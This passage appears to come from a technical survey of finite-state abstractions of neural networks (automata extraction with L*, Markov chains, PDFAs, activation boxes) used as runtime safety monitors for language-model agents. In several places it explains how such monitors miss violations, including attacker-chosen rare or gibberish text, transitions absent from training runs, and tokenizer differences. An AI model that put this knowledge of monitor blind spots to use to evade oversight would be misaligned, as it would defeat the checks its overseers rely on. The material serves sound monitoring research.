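# Finite abstract models of neural networks as runtime safety monitors

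## State machines, abstraction and runtime monitoring

A finite abstract model of a neural network is a small machine with a limited number of states that imitates part of the network's behaviour. The network may have billions of parameters, and nobody can work out its behaviour by reading them. The model is small enough for a person to draw on a page and for a computer to search every path through it. Engineers use such models to explain, test and monitor networks. A runtime monitor is a program that runs beside a system, follows it step by step, and raises an alarm or intervenes when the system breaks a stated rule or is about to.

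The method is older than language models. Clarke, Grumberg and Long, in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, verified programs, including one for a pipelined arithmetic circuit, by building and checking small abstract models of them. Large language models are harder to verify. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, point out that verification methods that take a network's parameters as input scale badly to networks of this size, and that a language model can give different answers to the same question. So it is an open question whether a model small enough to analyse can support a monitor that misses nothing, or at least one that catches enough to be worth running.

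### What there is to monitor

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. After "the kettle is on the", the output might be 0.6 for "stove", 0.2 for "table" and very little for every other token. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation starts again. The context window is the largest number of tokens the network can take as input.

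The network applies many layers of arithmetic to its input to produce its output. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. These vectors often have thousands of entries and can contain information about the text that is not evident from the chosen token.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM agent as a system that uses a language model to select and sequence actions from a set of tools. In a typical design, the model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to read a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model then continues. A monitor can therefore read tool calls as well as activations and text. Tool calls are the easiest to write rules about, because deleting a file is a definite event, whereas whether a paragraph is harmful is often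 a matter of judgement.

### Automata, properties and verdicts

The simplest finite model is the deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines it as having a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and input symbol. The automaton reads a sequence symbol by symbol and accepts it if the last state is accepting.

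An example is the rule that an agent must not read customer records unless it has logged in. The symbols are the agent's tool calls, the start state is Out, and the accepting states are Out and In.

| Present state | after "login" | after "logout" | after "read" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | In | Out | Violated |
| In | In | Out | In |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Given the calls login, read, logout, read, the automaton moves from Out to In, stays in In, returns to Out, and ends in Violated. This table works as a runtime monitor once it is attached to a live agent. The monitor does one lookup per call and stores only the current state. The agent can behave randomly, because "deterministic" describes only the automaton.

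Monitors of this kind give one of three verdicts, which Bollig writes as true, false and a question mark for "inconclusive". The login monitor outputs false on entering Violated. Until then its verdict is inconclusive, however well the agent behaves, because the next call might break the rule. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) work out the general theory in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. A finite run can refute "the bad state is never reached" but cannot by itself confirm it, and can confirm "a good state is eventually reached" but cannot by itself refute it. Both are temporal properties, statements about how a run unfolds over time, and are written in temporal logic with the operators "always" and "eventually". Some properties can be neither confirmed nor refuted by a monitor. One example is "every request eventually gets a reply", because after any finite run a missing reply may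 still come and a later request may still go unanswered. A monitor can refute a bounded version that requires a reply within ten steps.

Model checking tests the same properties on a model before the system runs. An algorithm explores all the runs the model allows and either proves the property or produces a run that violates it. A monitor checks only the current run and doesn't need a model, but a model can help it reach a verdict sooner. In one of Bollig's examples, each run of a system contains either a harmless event or an error, never both, and nothing of interest afterwards. Once the harmless event occurs, a monitor with a model of this system can confirm that no error will ever occur, which it could never confirm without the model.

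Finite models are attractive for language-model agents largely because they allow earlier verdicts. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, distinguishes monitors that filter forbidden patterns in the output, those that enforce rules of the domain, and those that predict violations. A shield goes further than an alarm by blocking every action outside a permitted list. In their review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety on agents, though with guarantees that extend only one or a few steps ahead.

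### Adding probabilities

Prediction requires some measure of what is likely. A discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) has a finite set of states and, for each state, fixed probabilities of moving to each state next, which sum to one. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a chapter by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, gives the example of a robot on a grid of six squares. From its first square, the robot stays put with probability 0.2, moves east with 0.35, south with 0.4 and south-east with 0.05. One square is labelled "hazard", and a typical property to check is that the robot avoids it forever with probability at least 0.9.

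The chain relies on the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the present one.

Consider an agent with four states. From Safe it moves to Risky with probability 0.1 and to Done with probability 0.9. From Risky it moves to Unsafe with probability 0.2 and back to Safe with probability 0.8. Done and Unsafe are final. Write s for the chance of ever reaching Unsafe from Safe, and r for the same chance from Risky. From Done the chance is zero, and from Unsafe it is one, so

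s = 0.1 × r + 0.9 × 0

r = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × s

Substituting the second line into the first gives s = 0.02 + 0.08s, so s = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 0.022 and r ≈ 0.217. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) quotes a theorem that equations of this form have exactly one solution once the states that cannot reach the target, here Done, are given the value zero. Adding up the probabilities of all routes from Safe to Unsafe gives the same value of s. The direct route has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, each extra detour through Risky and back multiplies that by 0.08, and the series sums to 0.02 / 0.92. Lecture slides for PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, use both methods for a die simulated with coin flips.

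A monitor that requires a 0.9 probability of staying safe is silent in Safe, where the probability is 0.978, and raises an alarm in Risky, where it is 0.783. These probabilities are computed beforehand, so at runtime the monitor only has to look up the present state. The alarm gives little advance warning, however, because 0.2 of the 0.217 risk in Risky comes from the next step.

### A language model is already a Markov chain

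Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that any model that predicts one token at a time, with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens, is equivalent to a finite Markov chain. Each state is a complete context, meaning any sequence of up to K tokens. Each transition appends the next token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest. The Markov assumption holds exactly because the state contains everything the next prediction depends on, so in principle no approximation is needed.

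They built one such chain in full. Their toy network read only zeros and ones and had a context window of three digits. They trained it on a 40-digit string in which each new digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 contexts of one to three digits, so they could prompt the network with each one and write down the whole transition table.

The transition table for a language model of ordinary size is too large to build. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, there are 50,000^1,000 possible full contexts, or about 10^4699. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, Zekri and colleagues estimate about 10^9632 non-zero transitions, compared with 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text. Model checkers can handle large chains, but the structure of the system matters. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in a survey also titled *Probabilistic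 Model Checking*, describe an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with chains of more than 10^10 states, which was feasible partly because the protocol is so regular.

Most strings of tokens are gibberish, but the number that make sense is still far too large. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of valid contexts at roughly T × b^(K−1), where b is the number of words that can sensibly come next. Even if b were 10, a window of 1,000 would leave more than 10^1003 contexts. A monitor also cannot ignore the gibberish, because an attacker can type it. The problem is worse for an agent, because the chain would also need probabilities for the files, databases and other people that determine what its tools return.

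### Grouping situations, and what soundness buys

An abstraction function assigns each concrete situation to one of a small number of abstract states. A common way to define the function is with predicates, which are yes-or-no facts about the situation. For example, a household robot might use the predicates "the stove is on" and "someone is in the kitchen". The function reduces everything about the kitchen to a yes or no for each predicate, which gives four abstract states. One of them is unsafe, with the stove on and nobody in the kitchen. With n predicates there are at most 2^n abstract states, even if the underlying system has infinitely many states.

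A finite model built on these states is a sound abstraction if it allows everything the real system can do. The standard way to build one is *existential abstraction*. As *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes it, the model has a transition from one abstract state to another whenever at least one situation in the first can lead to a situation in the second. Every real run then has a matching path through the model, step for step, so if no path in the model reaches an unsafe state, no real run does either.

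Abstraction can cause false alarms. Suppose the robot always arms an automatic cut-off before it lights the stove, so that the stove goes off when the last person leaves. The two predicates do not record whether the cut-off is armed, so the state "stove on, someone there" also covers situations where it is unarmed, which never arise in practice. In those situations, the model would reach the unsafe state as soon as the last person left. The model has to include that transition, so a monitor that relies on it will warn of a fire that cannot happen. Such a path is called a spurious counterexample. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to find predicates that rule the path out and build the model again. Here, adding the predicate "the cut-off is armed" would rule it out, but would also raise the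 maximum number of states from four to eight.

If a monitor on a sound model raises an alarm wherever the model allows a path to the unsafe state, it may raise false alarms but cannot miss a violation. This guarantee requires the monitor to evaluate the predicates correctly at runtime. If a camera or a second language model wrongly reports that someone is in the kitchen, the proof no longer applies. The predicates must also distinguish the cases that matter. Bollig describes a system whose faulty and fault-free runs look identical to the observer, so a sound monitor would have to raise the alarm on both.

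A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a language model can in principle produce any text unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens. Without such a cutoff, a sound abstract model that ignores probabilities must contain a path to every forbidden sentence, so it can't prove that the network avoids any of them. Soundness is more promising for tool calls than for free text, because ordinary software can block a requested action before it happens.

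Clarke and colleagues derived their sound model from the program's text, without ever examining the unabstracted model. A trained network has no comparable text, so researchers must either prove bounds that hold over whole regions of inputs or activations, which takes a lot of computation, or observe the network on examples.

### Fidelity and PAC guarantees

A finite model's fidelity is how closely it agrees with the system on some set of inputs. Suppose an algorithm learns an automaton by querying a network. If the automaton gives the same answer as the network on 990 of 1,000 test strings, its fidelity on those strings is 99%. Fidelity is easy to measure, but a high score can be misleading. If the network misbehaves on only five of the 1,000 strings, an automaton that never predicts misbehaviour scores 99.5% and is worthless as a monitor. The score also applies only to the test set, and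 an attacker will look for inputs outside it.

Under a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, an estimate from a sample is off by at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate the probability of moving from Risky to Unsafe to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for independent observations, requires ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) observations, which here means 738 visits to Risky. A margin of 0.01 requires about 18,400. The agent visits Risky roughly once every nine runs, so even the looser margin takes about 6,800 runs. If the estimate is 0.2 and the other probabilities are exact, the chance of reaching Unsafe from Risky is between 0.164 and 0.270. The monitor's decision to raise an alarm at Risky is then fairly secure, because the chance of staying safe is at most 0.836.

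The margin covers the error from a finite sample but not the error from a poor choice of states. Suppose that half of all sessions are harmless and always recover from Risky, while in the other half Risky leads to Unsafe with probability 0.4. On a first visit to Risky, the average probability is 0.2, as before. But an agent that has already recovered once is more likely to be in a harmless session, so on its second visit the probability drops to 0.15. This dependence on history violates the Markov assumption. The chain's answer of 0.217 is wrong for every session, because the true chance of reaching Unsafe from Risky is zero in the harmless ones and about 0.43 in the rest. More data would only make the estimate of the wrong number more precise. This can happen whenever the states are coarser than the facts that determine the system's behavior, and with 10^4699 contexts grouped into a few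 hundred states, they nearly always will be.

The guarantee also holds only for the conditions that produced the sample. If the real agent can go directly from Safe to Unsafe but never did so while the engineer was collecting runs, the learned chain has no such transition and the monitor will not warn of it.

### Counting errors

A monitor can err by raising an alarm on a run that would have ended well (a false alarm) or by raising no alarm before a violation (a missed violation). Suppose the four-state chain describes the agent exactly, and 10,000 runs start in Safe. About 1,000 enter Risky at some point and set off the alarm. Of those, 217 go on to Unsafe and 783 finish without harm. The monitor misses no violations, because every path to Unsafe runs through Risky. However, it raises an alarm on 8% of the harmless runs, and nearly four in five of its alarms are false.

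Many evaluations of monitors instead report a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case as riskier than a random good one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If each run is scored by the highest risk it reached, this monitor has an AUROC of 0.96, even though about four in five of its alarms are false. Both can be true because AUROC does not depend on how rare violations are. If the step from Safe to Risky were ten times rarer, the AUROC would rise to 0.996, while the share of alarms that are correct would fall slightly, from 22% to 20%.

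## Automata learned by querying a network

Engineers can write the login automaton by hand because they know its rule in advance. With a trained network they don't, so they have to derive the automaton from the network's behaviour. One way is to have a learning algorithm choose inputs, run the network on them, record the outputs, and build the smallest automaton that agrees with all of them. A method that learns from logged runs, by contrast, is limited to the inputs the logs contain.

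Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, learned automata by querying recurrent neural networks, which were then central to language processing. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, computing a new activation from each symbol and the previous activation. The activation is therefore all that it retains of the earlier sequence. In these experiments, each network ended in a classifier that accepted or rejected the string, as a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) does. Such a network is already a deterministic state machine, but it may have infinitely many states. Weiss and colleagues wanted a small machine with the same behaviour.

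### Angluin's L* algorithm

The starting point was L*, an algorithm published by Dana Angluin in 1987 that learns a DFA from a "teacher", which is anything that can answer two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner submits one string, and the teacher accepts or rejects it. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a complete automaton, and the teacher either approves it or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

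For example, L* can learn the language of all strings over the letters a and b that contain an even number of a's. L* keeps an observation table. Each row stands for a string that leads to some state, each column for a suffix, and each cell records whether the teacher accepts the row's string followed by the column's suffix. The table starts with one row and one column, both for the empty string. The empty string has zero a's, which is an even number, so the first entry is "accept".

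L* then tries the two one-letter extensions. The teacher accepts "b", so "b" matches the empty string's row. It rejects "a", which matches no existing row and so must lead to a new state. L* gives "a" its own row and tries its extensions. The string "aa" matches the empty string, and "ab" matches "a". Every extension now matches a row, so L* can define an automaton after five membership queries. The automaton has an accepting start state, Even, and a second state, Odd. The letter a switches between them, and b leaves the state unchanged. L* submits this automaton in an equivalence query, and the teacher approves it.

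A network trained on this language may have learned a different one. Suppose it rejects strings with exactly one a and accepts all others. The five membership queries have the same answers as before, so L* submits the same two-state automaton. This time the teacher should return a counterexample such as "aaa", which the automaton rejects and the network accepts. The automaton is in the same state after "aa" as after the empty string, but when another a is added to each, the network accepts "aaa" and rejects "a". The suffix "a" therefore separates "aa" from the empty string, and in the version of L* that Weiss and colleagues describe, it becomes a new column.

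| Row | nothing appended | "a" appended |
|---|---|---|
| empty string | accept | reject |
| a | reject | accept |
| aa | accept | accept |

The string "aa" no longer matches the empty string, so it becomes a third state. Its extensions "aaa" and "aab" have the same entries as "aa", so both letters lead from the third state back to itself. The new automaton matches the network exactly. The counterexample also exposes a fault in the network, which should have rejected "aaa" because it has an odd number of a's.

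If the teacher always answers correctly, L* finds the smallest DFA for any regular language. A neural network can serve as the teacher for membership queries, because anyone can run it on a string and read the result. Equivalence queries are hard, because there are infinitely many strings to compare.

### Approximating the equivalence query

The simplest substitute for an exact equivalence check is to test random strings, but this works badly when the automaton and the network rarely disagree. Weiss and colleagues instead build a second finite model from the network's activations and search for strings on which it differs from the learned automaton.

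The second model partitions all possible activations into finitely many classes, which are its abstract states. The search starts from the activation before any input, feeds in each letter, and records which class the new activation falls into. Each class takes its verdict and outgoing transitions from the first activation that reached it. Other activations in the class may behave quite differently, so the model is not sound. A sound abstraction would need transitions for every activation in the class.

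The search moves through the partition model and the L* automaton in parallel and pairs up their states. If the network and the automaton classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample. The search may also find two strings that reach the same class in the partition but different states in the automaton. L* submits only minimal automata, so some suffix must separate those two states. The search appends this suffix to both strings and runs the network on the results. If the automaton misclassifies either extended string, that string is a counterexample. If it classifies both correctly, the network gives them different classifications, so the partition is too coarse. The search then splits the class with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two sets of points with as wide a margin as it can. Each such split adds one class.

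Whether the search finds the error in the faulty network above depends on which class the activation after "aa" falls into. The search starts with a single class, so the activations after the empty string and after "a" share it, although the automaton puts them in different states, Even and Odd. The network accepts the first string and rejects the second, as the automaton predicts, so the search splits the class and starts again. Soon it reaches "aa". If this activation falls into the same class as the empty string's, the search finds no conflict, because the network accepts both strings and the automaton puts both in Even. It has already explored that class, so it never tries "aaa", and it reports no error in an automaton that is wrong about every string with three, five or seven a's. If "aa" falls into a class of its own, the search continues to "aaa" and finds the error.

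Weiss and colleagues took two precautions against early approval. They gave the search one accepted and one rejected string to start with. They also made the first split much finer than the later ones, cutting along the ten coordinates in which the conflicting activations differed most, which gives up to 1,024 classes. Early approval still happened once in a set of 54 experiments, when the search approved a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language. The search can't wrongly reject an automaton that agrees with the network, because it checks every counterexample on the network before returning it.

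### What the extractions found

The easiest tests were the Tomita grammars, seven benchmark languages over 0 and 1 whose automata need at most five states. For each language, Weiss and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 100 units, and their method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds.

They then generated random ten-state automata over three letters and trained nine networks on them, with up to 500 units per layer. Each extraction had a 30-second time limit. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states and the ninth had 155. On average they agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of random test strings, even strings of 1,000 letters. In the larger set of 54 experiments, which used alphabets of three or five letters, 36 extractions produced an automaton for exactly the language the network was meant to learn.

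A 1996 method by Omlin and Giles fixes the partition in advance by cutting every coordinate of the activation into equal intervals. Even two intervals per coordinate gave 2^50 classes for the smallest networks tested. The method had not finished on any of the nine networks after 1,000 seconds. Its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost none of the 1,000-letter strings. Refining the partition only on evidence is therefore a large improvement.

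The next language, balanced parentheses, has no exact DFA, because a finite machine cannot count unlimited nesting. The alphabet was the 26 letters plus the two parentheses, and the roughly 44,600 training strings had parentheses nested up to 11 deep. Every automaton L* proposed handled nesting correctly up to a fixed depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. Within 400 seconds the method reached depth 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. With random sampling in place of the partition search, L* reached only depth 2 on one network and depth 3 on the other, with agreement of 87% and 94%.

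For one of these two networks, a late counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, even though it had classified all of its training strings correctly. Such errors were common. Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses over 38 characters and scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that it also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. A third network, trained on strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order among letters, also had perfect test accuracy. L* proposed the intended automaton after 9.5 seconds, and the search took another 85 seconds to find that the network wrongly accepted "aca11".

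This is good evidence that the method can find faults before deployment. It looks less promising as a source of runtime monitors, because extraction is likely to be slowest and least accurate for the networks that most need monitoring. L* adds a state only when the network's outputs on actual strings require one, so a network that behaves erratically produces a larger automaton than one that has learned a simple rule. The automaton for the 1-to-5 network had 118 states when time ran out. The one for a network trained on flat lists in the JSON data format, over only eight symbols, ended with 441. Both automata agreed with their networks on every training string. For the email network, L* proposed a 134-state automaton after 178 seconds, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

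### From verdicts to next-symbol probabilities

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so a DFA, which only accepts or rejects a string, captures little of the model's behaviour. A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) is a closer match because it moves between states like a DFA but also has, in each state, a probability for each next symbol, including a symbol that ends the text.

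L* cannot be applied directly to a network that computes with real numbers, because it creates a state for every distinguishable pattern of answers and such a network may give a slightly different distribution after every text. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, therefore introduced a tolerance, t. Two rows of the observation table match if each probability in one is within t of the corresponding probability in the other. Each cell holds the probability of a string's last symbol given everything before it, because the probability of a whole string would shrink towards zero as the string grew, making all long strings look alike.

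Matching within a tolerance is not transitive, so there can be more than one way to sort the rows into states. With t = 0.1, a probability of 0.40 matches 0.48, and 0.48 matches 0.56, but 0.40 does not match 0.56. The algorithm forms groups in which every pair of rows matches, then splits them until each symbol leads from each group to only one group. A different choice of groups can give a different automaton.

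Weiss and colleagues tested this on recurrent language models with alphabets of 2 to 60 symbols. Three of the models had learned small languages in which the next symbol can depend on symbols arbitrarily far back, such as on whether the number of 0s so far is even. The algorithm recovered the structure of all three exactly, as automata with 9, 5 and 4 states. An n-gram model, which predicts the next symbol from only the last few, gave a different most likely next symbol than the network in 12% to 19% of cases.

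The results were much weaker on ten models trained on natural language, software and biological sequences, among other data, from SPiCe, a competition in predicting the next symbol of a sequence. The n-gram models came closest to the network on six of the ten, mostly those with larger alphabets. For a model with 33 symbols, the most likely next symbol under an automaton of 4,999 states differed from the network's 30% of the time, against 10% for the best n-gram model. With 60 symbols, the figures were 59% and 29%. The n-gram models were far larger, with well over 100,000 table entries each, and were built from five million samples. Their advantage suggests that recent symbols matter more in such data than the long-range structure that a PDFA can capture.

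The tolerance t also strongly affects the result. In one of the ten cases, the algorithm with t = 0.1 accepted a single-state automaton whose top symbol differed from the network's 38% of the time. With t = 0.05 and no cut-off for unlikely symbols, it produced an automaton with 152 states, and the disagreement fell to 9%.

Such an automaton would make a poor safety monitor even if it agrees well with the network on average. If a forbidden symbol has probability 0.08 in some contexts and zero in others, this difference alone will not separate the contexts at a tolerance of 0.1. In most of their runs, Weiss and colleagues also had the algorithm ignore continuations with probability below 0.01, because networks seldom learn a probability of exactly zero and the algorithm would otherwise create many meaningless states. But a violation in a well-behaved system is also a rare continuation, and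 an attacker can supply the unlikely text that leads to it.

The 2019 algorithm guarantees that, whenever it stops, its automaton is within the tolerance of the network on every string it has put in the table. This set grows as the algorithm runs but is always finite.

### When a finite automaton exists at all

In *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (2022), Mayr, Yovine and colleagues removed the ambiguity in the grouping by replacing the tolerance with fixed intervals. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal parts and treat two distributions as the same if each symbol's probability falls in the same part in both. If one distribution matches a second and the second matches a third, the first also matches the third, so the grouping is unique. However, probabilities as close as 0.499 and 0.501 can fall in different parts. They also stored the observations in a tree rather than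 a table. On randomly generated PDFAs, their algorithm was orders of magnitude faster than one based on a table and a tolerance.

A unique grouping makes it possible to characterize exactly which language models have a finite automaton. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, treat two texts as equivalent if the model's next-symbol distributions count as the same after any continuation added to both. The groups of equivalent texts form the *quotient* of the model, and the model is *regular* if there are finitely many groups. They prove that a model is regular exactly when some PDFA reproduces it up to the chosen intervals. If the model is regular and the teacher is perfect, their version of L* stops after finitely many steps and returns the smallest such PDFA.

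One of their examples shows what happens otherwise. The only letter is a, and after n letters the model continues with probability 0.4 if n belongs to a sequence with ever-growing gaps, such as 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, and with probability 0.6 for all remaining n. Predicting the next switch requires knowing the position in the sequence, which no finite number of states can record. L* would therefore add states forever if the probabilities were split into two intervals at 0.5, but a single state is enough with three intervals, because 0.4 and 0.6 both fall in the middle one. Whether a model is regular depends on how precisely the automaton has to match it.

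The same example shows a weakness of tolerances. A one-state automaton that always answers 0.5 is within 0.15 of every prediction the model makes. Yet Carrasco and colleagues prove that no algorithm that groups texts by that tolerance can find this automaton, because infinitely many texts would each need their own group.

A language model with a fixed context window is always regular, because its quotient cannot have more groups than there are contexts. In the earlier example, that bound is 10^4699, so regularity alone does not guarantee an automaton small enough to use. A useful automaton needs a quotient of perhaps a few thousand groups, and the theory gives no reason to expect one that small for unrestricted text.

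### GPT-2 under constraints

One way around this is to restrict what the model can write. In *Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) learned a PDFA from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, combined with a hand-written automaton that permits only certain symbols at each step. Forbidden symbols get a probability of exactly zero, so the learning algorithm can skip every text that contains them, which saves many queries to the model.

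In one experiment, the guide permitted only the ten digits, and GPT-2 generated 10,000 decimal numbers between 0 and 1. A PDFA learned with a time limit of 30 seconds generated another 10,000. Standard statistical tests found no significant difference between the two sets (p-values from 0.49 to 0.99). In a second test, the guide permitted all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, and the time limit was 300 seconds. The PDFA still matched the distribution of the first digit (p = 0.76), but a finer comparison of the numbers and a comparison of their lengths both showed clear differences.

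A second experiment compared how GPT-2 continues "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in", choosing from ten fields of study and keeping only the two most likely. With one setting of the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, medicine was the most likely field for both, with a probability of 0.57 for the man and 0.65 for the woman. With another setting, which leaves out the space before each word, art came first for both, at 0.72 and 0.80. "Medicine" is a single token under the first setting and three tokens under the second. A finite model learned from a language model therefore depends on the tokenizer settings, and a monitor learned under one setting may be wrong under another.

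In this setup, the guide alone keeps forbidden strings out of the output, because it removes forbidden symbols before sampling. The learned PDFA estimates how probability is distributed over the remaining strings, which could help predict problems but isn't needed to enforce the ban.

### Transformers

Today's language models are transformers, which process all the tokens of an input in parallel. The partition search needs a single activation that the network updates symbol by symbol, and transformers don't have one. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) worked with small encoder-only transformers, the same type as Google's BERT, which read a whole string and classify it. They first trained a recurrent network, which has such an activation, to imitate both the transformer's classifications and the 32-number vector from which the transformer computes them. Then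 they applied the 2018 extraction method to the recurrent network.

On eight of 16 simple languages, all of which the transformer had learned perfectly, the extracted DFA agreed with the transformer on every test string. On three that it had learned less well, agreement was between 95% and 99%. The transformer failed to learn the other five, and on four of these the DFA agreed with it on only 69% to 76% of strings. One of the five is the fifth Tomita grammar, which requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. It resembles the worked example above and needs only four states. The recurrent networks of 2018 had learned it easily, but the transformer classified 53% of the strings correctly, where guessing would give about 50%.

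The fifth result, on a language called Parity, is hard to interpret. The DFA agreed with the transformer 99.6% of the time, but the recurrent network it was extracted from agreed only 50% of the time. Since the DFA was a copy of the recurrent network, which was itself a copy of the transformer, it should not normally match the transformer so much better than the recurrent network did.

For languages that the transformer had not fully learned, the automata had about 30 states, though fewer than ten would describe the intended rule. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer memorised long patterns instead of learning the rule. That may be right, but some of the extra states could equally come from errors in the recurrent network's imitation of the transformer. The extra step also weakens the method's best property, its guarantee that counterexamples are genuine. L* now queries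 the recurrent network, so the guarantee covers only that network, and each counterexample has to be run on the transformer to see whether it holds there too.

### How far the method reaches

| Work | Network | Alphabet | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues, 2018 | recurrent classifiers | 2 to 38 symbols | up to 441 states |
| Weiss and colleagues, 2019 | recurrent language models | 2 to 60 symbols | up to 5,000 states, the limit they set |
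| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | small BERT-type classifiers | mostly 2 symbols | up to about 30 states |
| Carrasco and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2 under a guide | 10 digits or 994 tokens | learned in 30 or 300 seconds |

The size of the alphabet is a serious obstacle because the observation table needs an entry for every state followed by every symbol. With 5,000 states and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 250 million extensions, and each takes at least one run of the language model. An agent's tool calls are a more realistic target, since an agent may have only a few dozen tools. But a call's arguments and results matter too, and someone would first have to group them into a small set of symbols. Each membership query would also require rerunning the agent from the beginning on a sequence that L* chooses, which is only practical in a simulated environment.

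### What no algorithm can decide

Better engineering might raise these numbers, but some questions about recurrent networks and automata have no general solution. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) considers recurrent language models that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It proves that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every such model and every PDFA, whether the two are equivalent.

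The proof builds on an older result that a recurrent network can simulate any computer program. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) sets it out in more detail. For any program, one can build a network that simulates it while generating text whose only letter is a. One unit has the value 0 until the program halts and then changes to 1. While this unit is 0, the network gives probability 1/2 to another a and 1/2 to the end of the text. Once it becomes 1, the probabilities change. So the program never halts exactly when the network is equivalent to a one-state PDFA that always gives 1/2 to each. An algorithm that could always decide equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can.

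It follows that no algorithm can compute an exact distance between such a network and a PDFA, under any measure of distance, because the distance is zero exactly when the two are equivalent. A related result bears more directly on safety. If a DFA describes a set of forbidden strings, no algorithm can determine, for every network and every DFA, whether the network gives any of those strings a probability above a given threshold.

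Restricting the comparison to strings up to a fixed length makes it decidable, since there are finitely many of them. Marzouk shows that it is then EXP-hard, so in the worst case the running time must grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. There is one positive result: if a network's probabilities over all finite strings sum to one, an algorithm can approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that the network and the automaton give to any single string. It can list strings until the rest have too little total probability to affect the approximation. But this measure is too weak for a monitor. Every long string has a tiny probability under both models, so the two can disagree completely about what comes next in a long text and still count as close. Also, no algorithm can decide in general whether a network's probabilities sum to one.

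These worst-case results apply to networks that compute with unlimited precision. They rule out a general procedure that could replace the perfect teacher L* assumes, but someone could still prove equivalence for a particular simple network. A network on a real computer has finitely many possible activations, so a program could in principle check them all, but there are far too many for this to be practical.

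In practice, every extraction from a network ends when a search finds no counterexample. For the partition search, Weiss and colleagues state that approval does not guarantee equivalence. Random sampling gives a PAC guarantee. In their 2019 experiments, Weiss and colleagues tested each proposed automaton on up to 500 samples. If 500 independent samples show no disagreement, then with 95% confidence the true rate of disagreement is below about 0.6%, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no disagreement would be less than one in 20. A monitor built on that automaton and used for a million texts a day could still disagree with the network on about 6,000 of them. PAC guarantees also do not cover texts that an attacker chooses.

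## Boxes around the activations seen in training

Extracting an automaton takes many queries and works best on a network that reads one symbol at a time. Another kind of finite model has no transitions and takes less computation to build. Engineers record the activations that a network produces on its training data and enclose them in a few boxes. Each box is one abstract state, and everything outside the boxes is another. The monitor raises an alarm whenever a new activation falls outside all the boxes.

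Researchers developed these monitors for image classifiers, which must give every picture one of their learned labels, whatever it shows. The network's confidence is a poor guide to whether a picture is unfamiliar. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. For about 4,000 of them, the network gave one digit a probability of at least 0.95.

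### Building and checking the boxes

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) monitor the layers near the output, assuming that images of the same class produce similar activations there. They run the trained network on its training images, discard those it misclassifies, and record the activations of the rest. They then group each class's activations into clusters with the k-means algorithm, adding clusters until another one brings little improvement. Each cluster gets a box that spans, in every coordinate, the range from its smallest recorded value to its largest. At runtime, the monitor accepts the network's label if the activation lies in any box for that label. If it watches several layers, this must hold at every one of them.

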